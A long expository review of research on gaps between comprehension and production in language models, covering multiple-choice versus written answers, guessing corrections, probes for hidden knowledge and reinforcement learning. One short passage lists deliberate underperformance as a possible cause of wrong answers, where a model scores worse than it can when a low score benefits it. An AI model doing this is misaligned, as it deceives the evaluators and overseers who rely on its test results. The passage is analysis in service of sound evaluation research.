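The result fits the explanation well, though it covers only one feature of language. It also complicates the idea that probabilities show what a model knows and questions hide it. Pasternak proposes that probabilities are closer to a test of production and questions closer to a test of comprehension, because a question puts the sentence in the model's input. On that view, the small models in these studies are better at production than comprehension, while some of the large ones are better at comprehension. A simpler reading is that each method has its own task demands, and which matters more depends on the model and the sentence. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, found neither method consistently better for inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all".

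### False beliefs in base models

Base models may not answer questions at all, so they are an obvious case for a test with low demands. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) used such a test to study false beliefs. In each story, one character puts an object somewhere and a second character moves it. The first character sees the move in some stories but not in others. Each story ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "John thinks the wine is in the" or "John goes to get the wine from the". The researchers compared the probabilities that 17 models, some base models and others with further training, gave to the two places in 192 versions of these stories.

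At the end of pre-training, the largest OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion parameters, was correct in 98 per cent of false-belief cases when the sentence used "thinks" and in 83 per cent when it used "goes to get". Van Duijn and colleagues cite this study to show that a base model may have a competence that it can't express in the format a test requires.

The results for true beliefs weaken that conclusion. When the character had watched the object being moved and the sentence used "thinks", the same model was right only 35 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. People often say that someone "thinks" something when the speaker believes it is wrong, and the word seems to push models toward the place where the object isn't, which is the right answer only when the belief is false. Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that only a model that does well on both kinds of story deserves credit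 for understanding beliefs. Their study didn't ask the models questions about the same stories, so it can't show how much ability a question format would have hidden.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) provides a more direct comparison, on the harder problem of what one character believes about another's false belief. Base models of up to 32 billion parameters failed when they only had to complete the text. Qwen2.5-7B was right 9 per cent of the time as a base model and 94 per cent after training to follow instructions. The base model scored well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing because it usually gave the object's true colour instead of the one the character had in mind. Yet base models with 7 and 14 billion parameters could reach top scores when the prompt gave them an explicit framework for the problem. Plain completion had failed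 to reveal an ability these models had, so leaving out the question does not always make a test less demanding.

Tests that require action can be even more demanding. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) gave models false-belief problems both as questions and as tasks in which they had to act. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on the tasks were about an eighth of those on the questions. At that ratio, a model that answered 90 per cent of the questions correctly would succeed on a little over half of the tasks. GPT-5 showed no significant difference. Planning what to do is part of the ability measured by a test of persuasion, but it is a task demand in a test of whether a model understands beliefs.

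### Scoring the same poem twice

A model might assign different probabilities to the same text depending on whether the prompt treats the model as the writer or the reader. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) tested this with poems. They asked the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, and recorded the probability of each of the first 100 tokens in every poem.

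They then ran the same poems through the model again after different prompts, including a reworded request for a poem and "Here is a poem about a hedgehog, please rate it." The researchers only wanted the probabilities of the tokens in the poem, so the model never gave a rating. The probability of a token changed on average by 0.010 after the reworded request and by 0.034 after the request for a rating.

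Some of the difference came from how the prompts were worded. Across four prompts asking for a poem and three asking for an opinion, switching from writing to reading produced an average change about 1.8 times as large as rewording the same request did. The ratio ranged from 1.5 to 2.1 across five models. The effect was strongest at the start of a poem and faded as the poem went on.

Marklová and colleagues conclude that a prompt alone can create something like the human distinction between producing and perceiving, even in a model with a single mechanism for both. The effect is consistent but small. In Llama, the probabilities under the two kinds of prompt still correlated at about 0.97 to 0.98. The effect might also arise simply because a poem is an unusual reply to a request for a rating. Its first words would then be more surprising than they would be after a request for a poem, and the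 surprise would wear off once it was clear that a poem was under way.

The experiment shows that using the same weights for reading and writing does not guarantee the same probabilities in both. No word of a poem was right or wrong, so the experiment did not measure ability and can't show whether a model is better at one than the other.

### When producing is harder than checking

Computer scientists can prove some things about recognising and generating language without testing any model. They treat a language as a set of strings, such as all the valid programs in a programming language. Recognising means deciding whether a given string belongs to the set, and generating means producing strings that do.

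Generating a string is often easier than recognising one when the generator can choose what to produce. Peyrichou (2026) points out in *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* that a recogniser lacks this freedom because it has to handle whatever string it receives. For context-free grammars, which describe the nesting of brackets and phrases, a program can generate a valid string in a number of steps roughly proportional to its length. A standard recognition method takes a number of steps proportional to the cube of the length, so doubling the length multiplies the work by eight. For regular languages, the simplest class, the two tasks take about equally long.

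The contrast is sharper for logical formulas such as "(x or not y) and (y or z)". A formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for its letters makes the whole formula true. Nobody knows a method that quickly decides whether any given formula is satisfiable, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program can generate satisfiable formulas quickly by first picking values for the letters, then writing only clauses that those values make true. The paper also proves that every efficient generator uses some version of this method, starting from a hidden solution.

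Producing can also be harder than recognising. Yu and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some languages are quick to check but have no efficient generator that covers them. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves that generation with the help of a language model can be so hard that no fast method is likely to exist, even when checking an answer is quick and the model gives every possible string some probability. Repeated sampling would eventually find a valid string, but it takes 1/p tries on average, where p is the probability that a sample is valid. That is 50 tries if p = 0.02, and more than 10^30 if only one string of 100 zeros and ones is valid and all such strings are equally likely.

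Difficulty therefore depends largely on who sets the constraint. A programmer can easily write a program with a security flaw by planting the flaw first, but may struggle to find one in a program that someone else wrote. Fixing the flaw without breaking anything may be harder still, though automated tests can check the result in seconds. Most exam questions are of the constrained kind, because the examiner decides which answers count.

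These theorems describe how the work grows as strings get longer, usually in the worst case, so they can't predict a gap on a particular test. They also leave out a practical limit on language models, which do a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token they write. A model that must reply with a single letter can do very little computation for a long check. If it can write out its working, it can do much more, and may solve a problem that it would have misjudged if it had answered immediately. A multiple-choice test can remove this advantage by letting the model reason before it chooses.

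Learning to generate can also be easier than learning to recognise. A classic theorem by Mark Gold shows that a learner who sees only valid examples cannot always work out which language they come from. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan later proved that such a learner can always reach a point where it generates new valid strings. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) add that the number of examples needed can be unmanageably large, even for regular languages. Generating can be easier because the learner can keep to strings that are certain to be valid, but it loses this advantage when someone asks for a particular sentence.

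## Gaps measured between recognition and production in language models

Language models can show a gap between comprehension and production much like a child's. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Language production is harder than comprehension for children and language models*, found that models trained only on text and models trained on text and images were both better at comprehension than production. The gap was smaller in models with more training, much as older children say a larger share of the words they understand. It was larger for predicates, such as verbs, than for nouns. In Alcock's study, verbs also made up a smaller share of the words East African infants said than of the words they understood.

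Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to the structure of the two tasks, because a speaker usually has more options to choose from than a listener. Language models face the same difference, but they don't have to control speech muscles, and Hu and colleagues assume they have no wish to communicate. If that assumption is right, a gap can arise without differences in motor control or motivation. Both may still contribute to the gap in children, along with task structure.

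The one-page abstract gives no figures, so it doesn't show how much of a child's gap this explanation would cover. It also doesn't mention correcting for guessing, so guessing could explain some of the decline with training, as in Hu and Frank's comparison of choosing and writing.

### Judging an answer and giving one

In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) tested 14 models as both listeners and speakers. The models judged whether a piece of language was appropriate or correct when they were listeners, and had to produce such language themselves when they were speakers. Both roles used the same underlying items in each of three tasks.

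The first task used German questions with false assumptions about politics. A harmless English example is "How old is the current king of France?" A speaker succeeded by rejecting the assumption. The speakers' answers came from earlier studies, in which nobody had warned the models that anything was wrong with the questions. The listeners saw the question, a statement of the false assumption and an answer, and had to say whether the answer accepted the assumption, rejected it or was unclear. Unlike the speakers, they did not have to notice the problem themselves, as with the list of possible flaws in a program.

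This task covered only three models and two sets of questions. Picking one of three labels at random is right a third of the time, so the middle column below shows the judging scores corrected for guessing. Sieker and Zarrieß did not make this correction.

| Model and question set | Judging | Judging, corrected | Answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, scenarios | 33% | 0% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B, claims | 38% | 7% | 10% |
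| Llama 8B, scenarios | 44% | 16% | 16% |
| Llama 8B, claims | 43% | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-4o, scenarios | 78% | 67% | 84% |
| GPT-4o, claims | 63% | 45% | 38% |

The models score higher on judging in five of the six rows before the correction, but in only one after it. The correction assumes that a model that is guessing picks the three labels equally often, which may be wrong if it tends to pick one label more than the others. Even so, these results are poor evidence that the models could recognise a false assumption but not reject one.

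Guessing causes the same problem in the second task, which tested deduction in English. As listeners, models judged whether a conclusion followed from some statements. As speakers, they filled in a missing colour to make the conclusion follow. Ten of the 14 models scored between 41 and 56 per cent as listeners, when guessing would score about 50. Llama 8B scored 51 per cent as a listener and 3 per cent as a speaker, so despite the 48-point gap, it may have had almost no ability in either role. GPT-5 got perfect scores in both roles. GPT-4.1 did much better as a speaker, with 69 per cent against 41 as a listener.

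Some models also failed to answer in the required form. Qwen-3-14B gave no usable answers as a speaker in the deduction task and scored zero, which produced an apparent gap of 54 points. As a listener, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave usable judgments only 5 per cent of the time and scored 5 per cent. Sieker and Zarrieß advise caution about such cases, which reflect instruction-following more than logic.

The third task gives the best evidence of a real gap. It concerned words that are too weak for their context, as when someone says "a sun" although there is only one. Listeners judged whether a finished German sentence was appropriate. Speakers filled a blank with one of two words, such as the German for "the" or "a". Each role had two possible answers, so guessing would not favour either. But the speaker's task was a forced choice, like picking *Löffel* from a list of German words, so it did not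 fully test productive knowledge.

Ten of the 14 models did better as listeners than as speakers. Qwen-3-14B judged 98 per cent of the sentences correctly but chose the right word only 42 per cent of the time, a gap of 56 points. About a third of its choices were unusable. If the 42 per cent figure counts those as errors, the model was right in about 64 per cent of its usable choices, and the gap falls to 34 points. Olmo-2-13B had a larger gap, 71 points, but only 38 per cent of its choices were usable. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a reverse gap. Both chose the right word every time but judged only 86 and 82 per cent of the sentences correctly. Two of the smallest models, Olmo-2-7B and Llama 8B, were also better speakers than listeners, so a reverse gap does not by itself show that a model is strong.

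The results for individual words suggest that the ordinary gap may have come from a tendency to repeat an earlier word. After a sentence containing "a", many models nearly always chose "a" where it was right, but chose "the" no more often than chance where "the" was right. The same models reliably rejected a misplaced "a" when they judged finished sentences, so they could make the distinction but did not apply it consistently when choosing a word.

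Sieker and Zarrieß also checked whether a model that judged an item correctly was more likely to get the same item right as a speaker. This was true of GPT-4o, which rejected 61 per cent of the false claims when its judgment was right and 5 per cent when it was wrong. Llama 8B showed the opposite pattern, rejecting 9 per cent when its judgment was right and 26 per cent when it was wrong. In the task with "the" and "a", most models did worse as speakers on items they had judged correctly than on items they had judged incorrectly. Sieker and Zarrieß conclude that judging and speaking are only weakly linked in current models.

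These comparisons are less reliable than the totals. Qwen-3-14B misjudged so few sentences that its figure for misjudged items is based on only a few cases. In the deduction task, a model that answered "true" to everything would be right on exactly the items with valid conclusions. If the missing colour was easier to supply for those items, judgement and production would seem positively related even though the model had not assessed any of the conclusions. If it was harder, they would seem negatively related. Mistral 7B filled in the right colour for 24 per cent of the items it judged correctly and 79 per cent of those it misjudged. A tendency to give the same judgement regardless of the item explains this odd result at least as well as two separate abilities do.

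### What a model has read

Training text can affect production and recognition differently. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2026), in *Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs*, trained small models of the same design on different collections of 10 million words, roughly what a child hears between the ages of two and five. One collection was adults' speech to children, another was text from educational web pages, and a third contained only web sentences of up to six words.

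To test production, they gave each model 50 common sentence openings from children's speech and 50 from web pages. The models completed each opening three times. After a tenth of its training, the model trained on speech to children continued "I like to play with my" with "toys", while the web model wrote "be a few of the world". Another language model, whose ratings Bunzeck and Zarrieß had checked against experts' judgments, decided whether each sentence was acceptable. They also ran three minimal-pair tests called BLiMP, Zorro and MultiBLiMP. These were the results at the end of training:

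| Test | Speech to children | Web pages | Short web sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's openings | 92.8% | 44.1% | 59.9% |
| Web openings | 44.1% | 21.1% | 38.2% |
| BLiMP | 63.7% | 68.0% | 61.9% |
| Zorro | 73.8% | 76.6% | 68.7% |
| MultiBLiMP | 58.6% | 91.0% | 52.9% |

The model trained on speech to children wrote far more acceptable sentences than the web model, even when given openings from web text. But it scored 4.3, 2.8 and 32.4 points lower on the three minimal-pair tests, which included MultiBLiMP, a test of agreement (as in "the keys are") that uses sentences from real texts. A tester who had only those scores would have concluded that the web model was better at producing English.

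One reason for the difference is sentence length. The web model wrote sentences of 15 to 20 words, while the model trained on speech to children wrote short ones. If a model has a 4 per cent chance of making an error at each word, it will complete a six-word sentence without error 78 per cent of the time, but a 17-word sentence only 50 per cent of the time. The model trained on short web sentences helps to separate the effect of length from other causes. On children's openings, it closed about a third of the gap between the other two models. On web openings, it came close enough to the model trained on speech to children that the difference could be chance. Familiarity must matter as well, since the children's openings suit a model trained only on conversation with children.

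Bunzeck and Zarrieß describe their result as a split between comprehension and production. But minimal-pair tests are not purely receptive, so it is safer to say that a model can reliably prefer the better of two given sentences and still write bad ones. Conversely, a model that writes simple sentences well may not have learned the rules needed for complicated ones, and three-word answers about toys will not show whether it has.

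### Pronouns

Producing and interpreting can also differ when no answer is wrong. After reading "John infuriated Bill", people asked to continue the story tend to mention John next, because he presumably did something infuriating. After "John praised Bill", they tend to mention Bill. If the next sentence already begins with "He", people lean further towards John in both cases. The reason is that speakers use pronouns more readily for the subject of the previous sentence, and readers allow for this:

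P(John | "he") = P("he" | John) × P(John) / P("he")

Suppose a speaker is equally likely to mention John or Bill next, and would say "he" 80 per cent of the time for John and 40 per cent for Bill. A listener who hears "he" should then give John a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or two-thirds.

Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, looked for the same shift in four models, using 541 sentences in each task. They asked about the sentences in four ways, including having the model choose a man, continue the story or answer yes or no. They could not simply compare probabilities, because a model gives "he" the same probability whichever man the pronoun refers to.

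The shift appeared in only six of the 16 combinations of model and question, and never in Qwen2.5 32B. In people, the preference for the subject was 17 points stronger in interpretation than in production for verbs like "infuriate" and 35 points stronger for verbs like "praise". Llama 70B came close when it answered yes or no, with differences of 21 and 31 points, but Lam and colleagues treat this as an isolated match. The models' results were generally least human-like when they were asked to continue the story, even though the human participants had done the same task.

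The results depended heavily on how the question was worded. A researcher who had tried only one wording could have accurately reported that Llama 8B shares a human asymmetry or, with a different wording, that it doesn't. The results can't show whether the models understood pronouns better or worse than they produced them.

### When models write better than they judge

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that language models reverse the human gap between understanding and production. It argues that models learn to produce expert-looking work directly from examples, without the understanding that a person would need first. Its formal claim is that if a person and a model write equally well, the person will understand better. Suppose a model succeeds at 80 per cent of writing tasks and 85 per cent of the matching multiple-choice tasks, while people score 75 and 95. These scores would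 fit the claim, although the model also does better at choosing than at writing.

The experiments compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. In ten of the 13, at least one model beat people at writing responses but lost to them at choosing between responses. In seven, both models did. In the image experiments, the systems that chose pictures were less accurate than people but more accurate than the systems that generated pictures. This is the usual gap, with choosing ahead of producing, although different systems did the two tasks.

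How well a model picks the right answer depends heavily on the wrong answers offered with it. When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of a news article, it scored 100 per cent when the other summaries were on unrelated topics and 19 per cent when they were subtly wrong. People did well in both cases. Hu and Frank point out that such deliberately hard options may explain why this study found production ahead of recognition while theirs found the opposite. A model writing its own summary can also keep to the parts of the article it can handle.

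*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) later found a different mismatch, between explaining an idea and using it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. The title refers to Potemkin villages, the fake villages of Russian legend that were only facades.

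Their argument concerns what an exam can show. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept, and let F be the set of interpretations, right and wrong, that people actually have. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S such that

if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Anyone who misunderstands a concept in a way that people do would get at least one question in the keystone set S wrong. A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku well can reasonably assume that the pupil would recognise one. This inference holds only for interpretations in F, the ways that people might understand the concept. A model that misunderstands haiku in a way that no person does may answer every question in S correctly and still be wrong about haiku.

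Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, the researchers asked it to classify examples, write an example that met certain conditions, and edit one so that it did or didn't fit the concept. On average, the models failed 40 per cent of the writing tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. They misclassified about 27 per cent of the examples, which the paper reports as a 55 per cent failure rate because it scales the rate so that random guessing counts as 100 per cent.

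The models made fewer mistakes when recognising examples than when writing them, but scored lower on recognition after correction for guessing. The corrected score compares knowledge more fairly. On either score, the results don't fit a simple division into good production and poor comprehension. The models had to produce both the definition and the new example, and they did far better at the definition, which they could have learned almost word for word from textbooks.

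It is unclear whether people would do better. Mancoridis and colleagues describe mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they did not test people on the same tasks. A student who can define the sunk cost fallacy may well miss it in a long post about a quarrel between housemates.

Each model also wrote an example, or a deliberate non-example, of a concept and was then asked in a new session whether the text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 still failed 39 per cent of the writing tasks and 52 per cent of the editing tasks. A tester who took a model's agreement with its own work as a sign of understanding would miss most of those failures.

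### Answering without the question

A multiple-choice score can also be too high because the options give the answer away. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It then took parts of well-known benchmarks that it had not trained on:

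| Benchmark | Score without the question | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |
| MMMU-Pro, which also has images | 51% | 10% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, with ten options per question instead of four. The extra options should make guessing less useful, but a language model wrote them, and they apparently differ from the right answers in ways another model can learn. TruthfulQA had cut its options from four to two because the right answer was often the odd one out, but that did not solve the problem either.

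The usual correction for guessing doesn't remove this advantage. It turns the 41 per cent that the model scored on MMLU-Pro without seeing the questions into (0.41 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 34 per cent, as if the model knew a third of the answers. A child who picks the gazelle because the other pictures show household objects has at least understood something about the word, but the model was given no question to understand.

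The experiment shows that the answer options contain clues, but it doesn't measure how much models rely on them in an ordinary test, because Chandak and colleagues trained their model specifically to find them. Without that training, Qwen3-4B scored 23 per cent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that can see the question may not need the clues. Still, a high multiple-choice score is weak evidence of knowledge unless the tester also reports the same model's score with the question removed.

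Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it means the same as a reference answer. They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on difficult mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers exactly. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the program and 1 is perfect agreement, a small checking model scored 0.97 and multiple-choice results scored 0.26. In 85 per cent of the cases where the multiple-choice result disagreed with the program, Qwen2.5-7B got the problem right with options and wrong without them.

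A reference answer also makes checking answers much easier. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 with one and 0.72 without. The method works less well when a question has many correct answers that look nothing alike. It also can't use questions that depend on their options, such as "Which of these is a mammal?", so Chandak and colleagues filtered out unsuitable questions before testing. Dropping the options affected some models more than others, changing the ranking of several as well as their scores.

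### The same comparison on newer models

Models released in 2026 still score lower when they have to write the answer than when they choose it from a list. *ORQA* (2026) tested professional knowledge with 480 six-option questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 62.4 per cent, and GPT-5.4 was second at 60.3. Without the options, scores were 7 to 9 points lower and the leading models ranked in the same order. Guessing could account for nearly all of this drop, because correcting 62.4 per cent for guessing among six options gives 54.9, which is 7.5 points lower.

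*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) removed the four options from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The average score of 11 models fell from 66 to 51 per cent, and the best model's score fell from 91 to 77. Correcting for guessing lowers the multiple-choice scores to about 55 and 88 per cent, which leaves gaps of 4 points for the average and 11 for the best model. Some of the 11 points may come from the grading, because a panel of language models marked the written answers and counted tied votes as wrong. A question written with options in mind can also have more than one reasonable answer without them.

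In the same experiment, there were ten questions out of 79 that none of the 18 models answered correctly without options, and almost none that all of them missed with options. Guessing alone could produce this difference, so it isn't strong evidence that the options bring out hidden knowledge. If 18 models each guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

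The gap can vary with the language as well as the model. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared multiple-choice and free-response scores on questions about the news. Multiple-choice scores were 11 points higher for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 points higher for GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model. Guessing alone would make the gap larger for the weaker model. For GPT-5 on questions in Arabic, the gap was 32 points.

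Totals also hide items on which a model does better without options. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) asked models about long recordings in both formats and graded the written answers on a scale. About 39 per cent of the written answers were partly right. The rest fell into four groups:

| | Written answer right | Written answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right option chosen | 21% | 19% |
| Wrong option chosen | 6% | 15% |

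When a model chose the right option, it therefore wrote a wrong answer almost as often as a right one, leaving aside partly right answers. Some of the 19 per cent must be lucky guesses. The 6 per cent are harder to explain by luck, since a model can hardly write the right answer by accident. On one question about the gist of a recording, all five models compared wrote the right answer, but four chose a more dramatic wrong option when shown the list of options.

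The way letters are assigned to answers can be enough to cause a reverse gap, where a model does better in free text than in multiple choice. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) tested how well models judged the urgency of medical cases. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model was right 71.7 per cent of the time in free text and 55.0 per cent when it had to pick a letter. It repeatedly chose B when the answer was C, though it gave the right urgency level for nearly all of those cases in free text. Shuffling which letter went with which level raised its multiple-choice score to 69.8 per cent but made little difference to two larger models.

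## Knowledge and skill that models have but do not show

A model may fail to write an answer because it doesn't know the answer, but there are at least four other possible reasons. One is that the model has stored the answer but has trouble retrieving it. It hardly ever gives the answer to a plain question, but it does when the prompt includes a cue, such as the passage where the fact usually appears. The best evidence of this is a cue that elicits the answer without containing it. People have the same trouble when a word is on the tip of their tongue. A learner of German may be unable to think of *Löffel* until someone gives her the first letter.

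A model may also give a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. The right answer still has a noticeable probability and turns up now and then in repeated samples, but the model usually writes something else. Similarly, a German who says "I become a steak" in an English restaurant may well know the verb "get", but "become" comes to mind first because it sounds like *bekommen*, the German for "get".

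Training meant to discourage certain kinds of reply may also have discouraged the answer. A tester would suspect this if an earlier version of the model gave the answer, or if a very small amount of further training brought it back. Language learners also avoid some constructions. In 1974 the linguist Jacquelyn Schachter found that Chinese and Japanese students made few mistakes with English relative clauses, largely because they wrote so few of them.

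Finally, a model may deliberately do worse than it can, as a pupil might to stay in an easier class. Testers would have reason to suspect this if the model did worse only when a low score would benefit it.

A wrong answer looks the same in all these cases as it does when the model knows nothing, so researchers need a test of knowledge that doesn't depend on what the model writes.

### Ranking answers instead of writing them

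Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowing a fact as ranking right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one, and use the model to give each answer a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

K depends on how the researchers score the answers. They used three "external" scores, which rely only on the model's output probabilities: the probability that the model writes the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The "internal" score came from a probe that read the model's activations as it processed a question and an answer. If K is clearly higher with the internal score than with any external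 one, the model has what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge.

One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B for six answers, leaving out the length-adjusted ones:

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
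| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Ranking the answers by how likely Gemma is to write them puts the correct answer first in only three pairs, and Gemma would usually answer "BMW". Asking Gemma whether each answer is true raises the total to five, and the probe gets all eight. But K measures only the order of the answers. The probe gave all six a probability below one half, even "Volvo Buses", so it would have rejected them all if used to classify each answer as true or false.

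Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemma and two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model wrote 1,000 answers per question, another language model marked them, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was missing. The internal score gave a higher K than every external one for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average difference was 40 per cent, which would turn a K of 0.5 into 0.7. It was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama 3 8B, because asking Llama whether answers were true already revealed much of what the probe could find.

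On 9 per cent of the questions, the model never wrote the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The figure was 7.2 per cent when counting only those questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1 per cent. More sampling is unlikely to help with such answers. Accuracy was 21.2 per cent when the model took the most probable token at each step, and 23.7 per cent when the probe chose from the 1,000 samples. It would have been 32.0 per cent if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

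Linguists would call this a receptive test, because the researchers supply the answer and the model only has to process it. It is harder than most picture tests because the wrong options are the model's own mistakes, but partial knowledge may still be enough to pass. If Gemma only linked the question to buses, it might rank "Volvo Buses" first. Luck could also explain some cases, since a random ranking would put the right answer above ten wrong ones one time in 11. As with any probe, this one may have found information that the model never uses. The study is good evidence that these models have receptive knowledge they don't express, but it doesn't show that a better prompt would get them to write the answers.

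### Facts that a model stores but cannot reach

An earlier experiment showed that a model can memorise a fact and still be unable to answer a question about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models on biographies of invented people, taught them to answer questions about some of the people, and tested them on the others. Models trained on only one biography per person could reproduce the biographies but answered very few of the test questions. Models trained on several versions of each biography, with different wording and sentence order, answered most of the questions.

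Suppose a model's only training text about Mira Holt reads "Mira Holt was born in May 1971. She grew up in Leeds and studied botany." The model can learn to write "botany" after these exact words without connecting it to her name. It may then fail to answer when asked what Mira Holt studied, because the question doesn't contain the words that led to "botany". If other versions of the text mention her degree first or leave out Leeds, her name is the only cue that always works, so the model learns to use it. Similarly, many people can recite the alphabet perfectly but have to start a few letters back to say what comes before R.

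Large models show a similar pattern with real facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the 100 or so words that came before the fact in the article and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. This is a productive test with a generous hint, like the fill-in-the-blank test that Laufer and Nation gave learners. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article. Two followed the order of the article, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

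The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but couldn't directly recall 26 to 34 per cent. Part of this difference comes from the scoring. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passed all four. If a model had an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each test, it would appear to store 99 per cent of the facts and recall 66 per cent, even though the tests were equally hard. Results for the same fact are not independent, so the effect must be smaller, but the figures probably overstate the gap.

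Comparing the two directions gives better evidence. GPT-5 recalled 83 per cent of the facts it had stored when the question ran in the same direction as the article, and 74 per cent when the question was reversed. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and easier for nine. Guessing among four options would shrink a difference between the two directions, but not remove it. The models seem to have learned the connection in both directions, but they needed to see the answer to use it reliably in reverse.

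Writing out intermediate steps helped models recall simple facts a good deal, even though such facts don't need to be worked out. Models trained to reason this way could then give 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5 to 20 per cent of the facts they hadn't stored. This suggests that the steps mostly help with retrieval, as when someone tries to remember a name by thinking of where she last heard it. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) also found that reasoning let models give correct answers they effectively couldn't reach without it. But when a model invented a fact while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

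Models don't always use reasoning well by default to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on general-knowledge questions, and the models recalled more when the prompt told them to think step by step. They don't need that instruction for mathematics.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

When developers train a model with reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, the model attempts each problem several times and a program rewards the correct attempts. Scores often rise sharply. The model may have gained the skills to solve new problems, or it may just be more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time.

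In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after reinforcement learning, giving them varying numbers of attempts at each problem. They counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was right. The trained models solved more problems with a single attempt, but the original models solved more when given enough attempts, often tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

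An example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the original model solves problem A 30 per cent of the time and problem B 5 per cent of the time. Training raises A to 90 per cent but lowers B to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 17.5 to 45 per cent. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

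Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes some of a model's existing solutions more frequent and others rarer. If so, it unintentionally discourages some correct answers. They checked by hand whether the original model was just guessing, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. The original model also gave fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though that comparison covered only two problems. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, instead raised the whole curve.

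*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) supports their view. A better way of sampling from a base model, with no further training, did about as well on a single attempt as a leading reinforcement learning method. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that this kind of reinforcement learning does promote correct reasoning, and that a solution should count only if both its reasoning and its answer are right.

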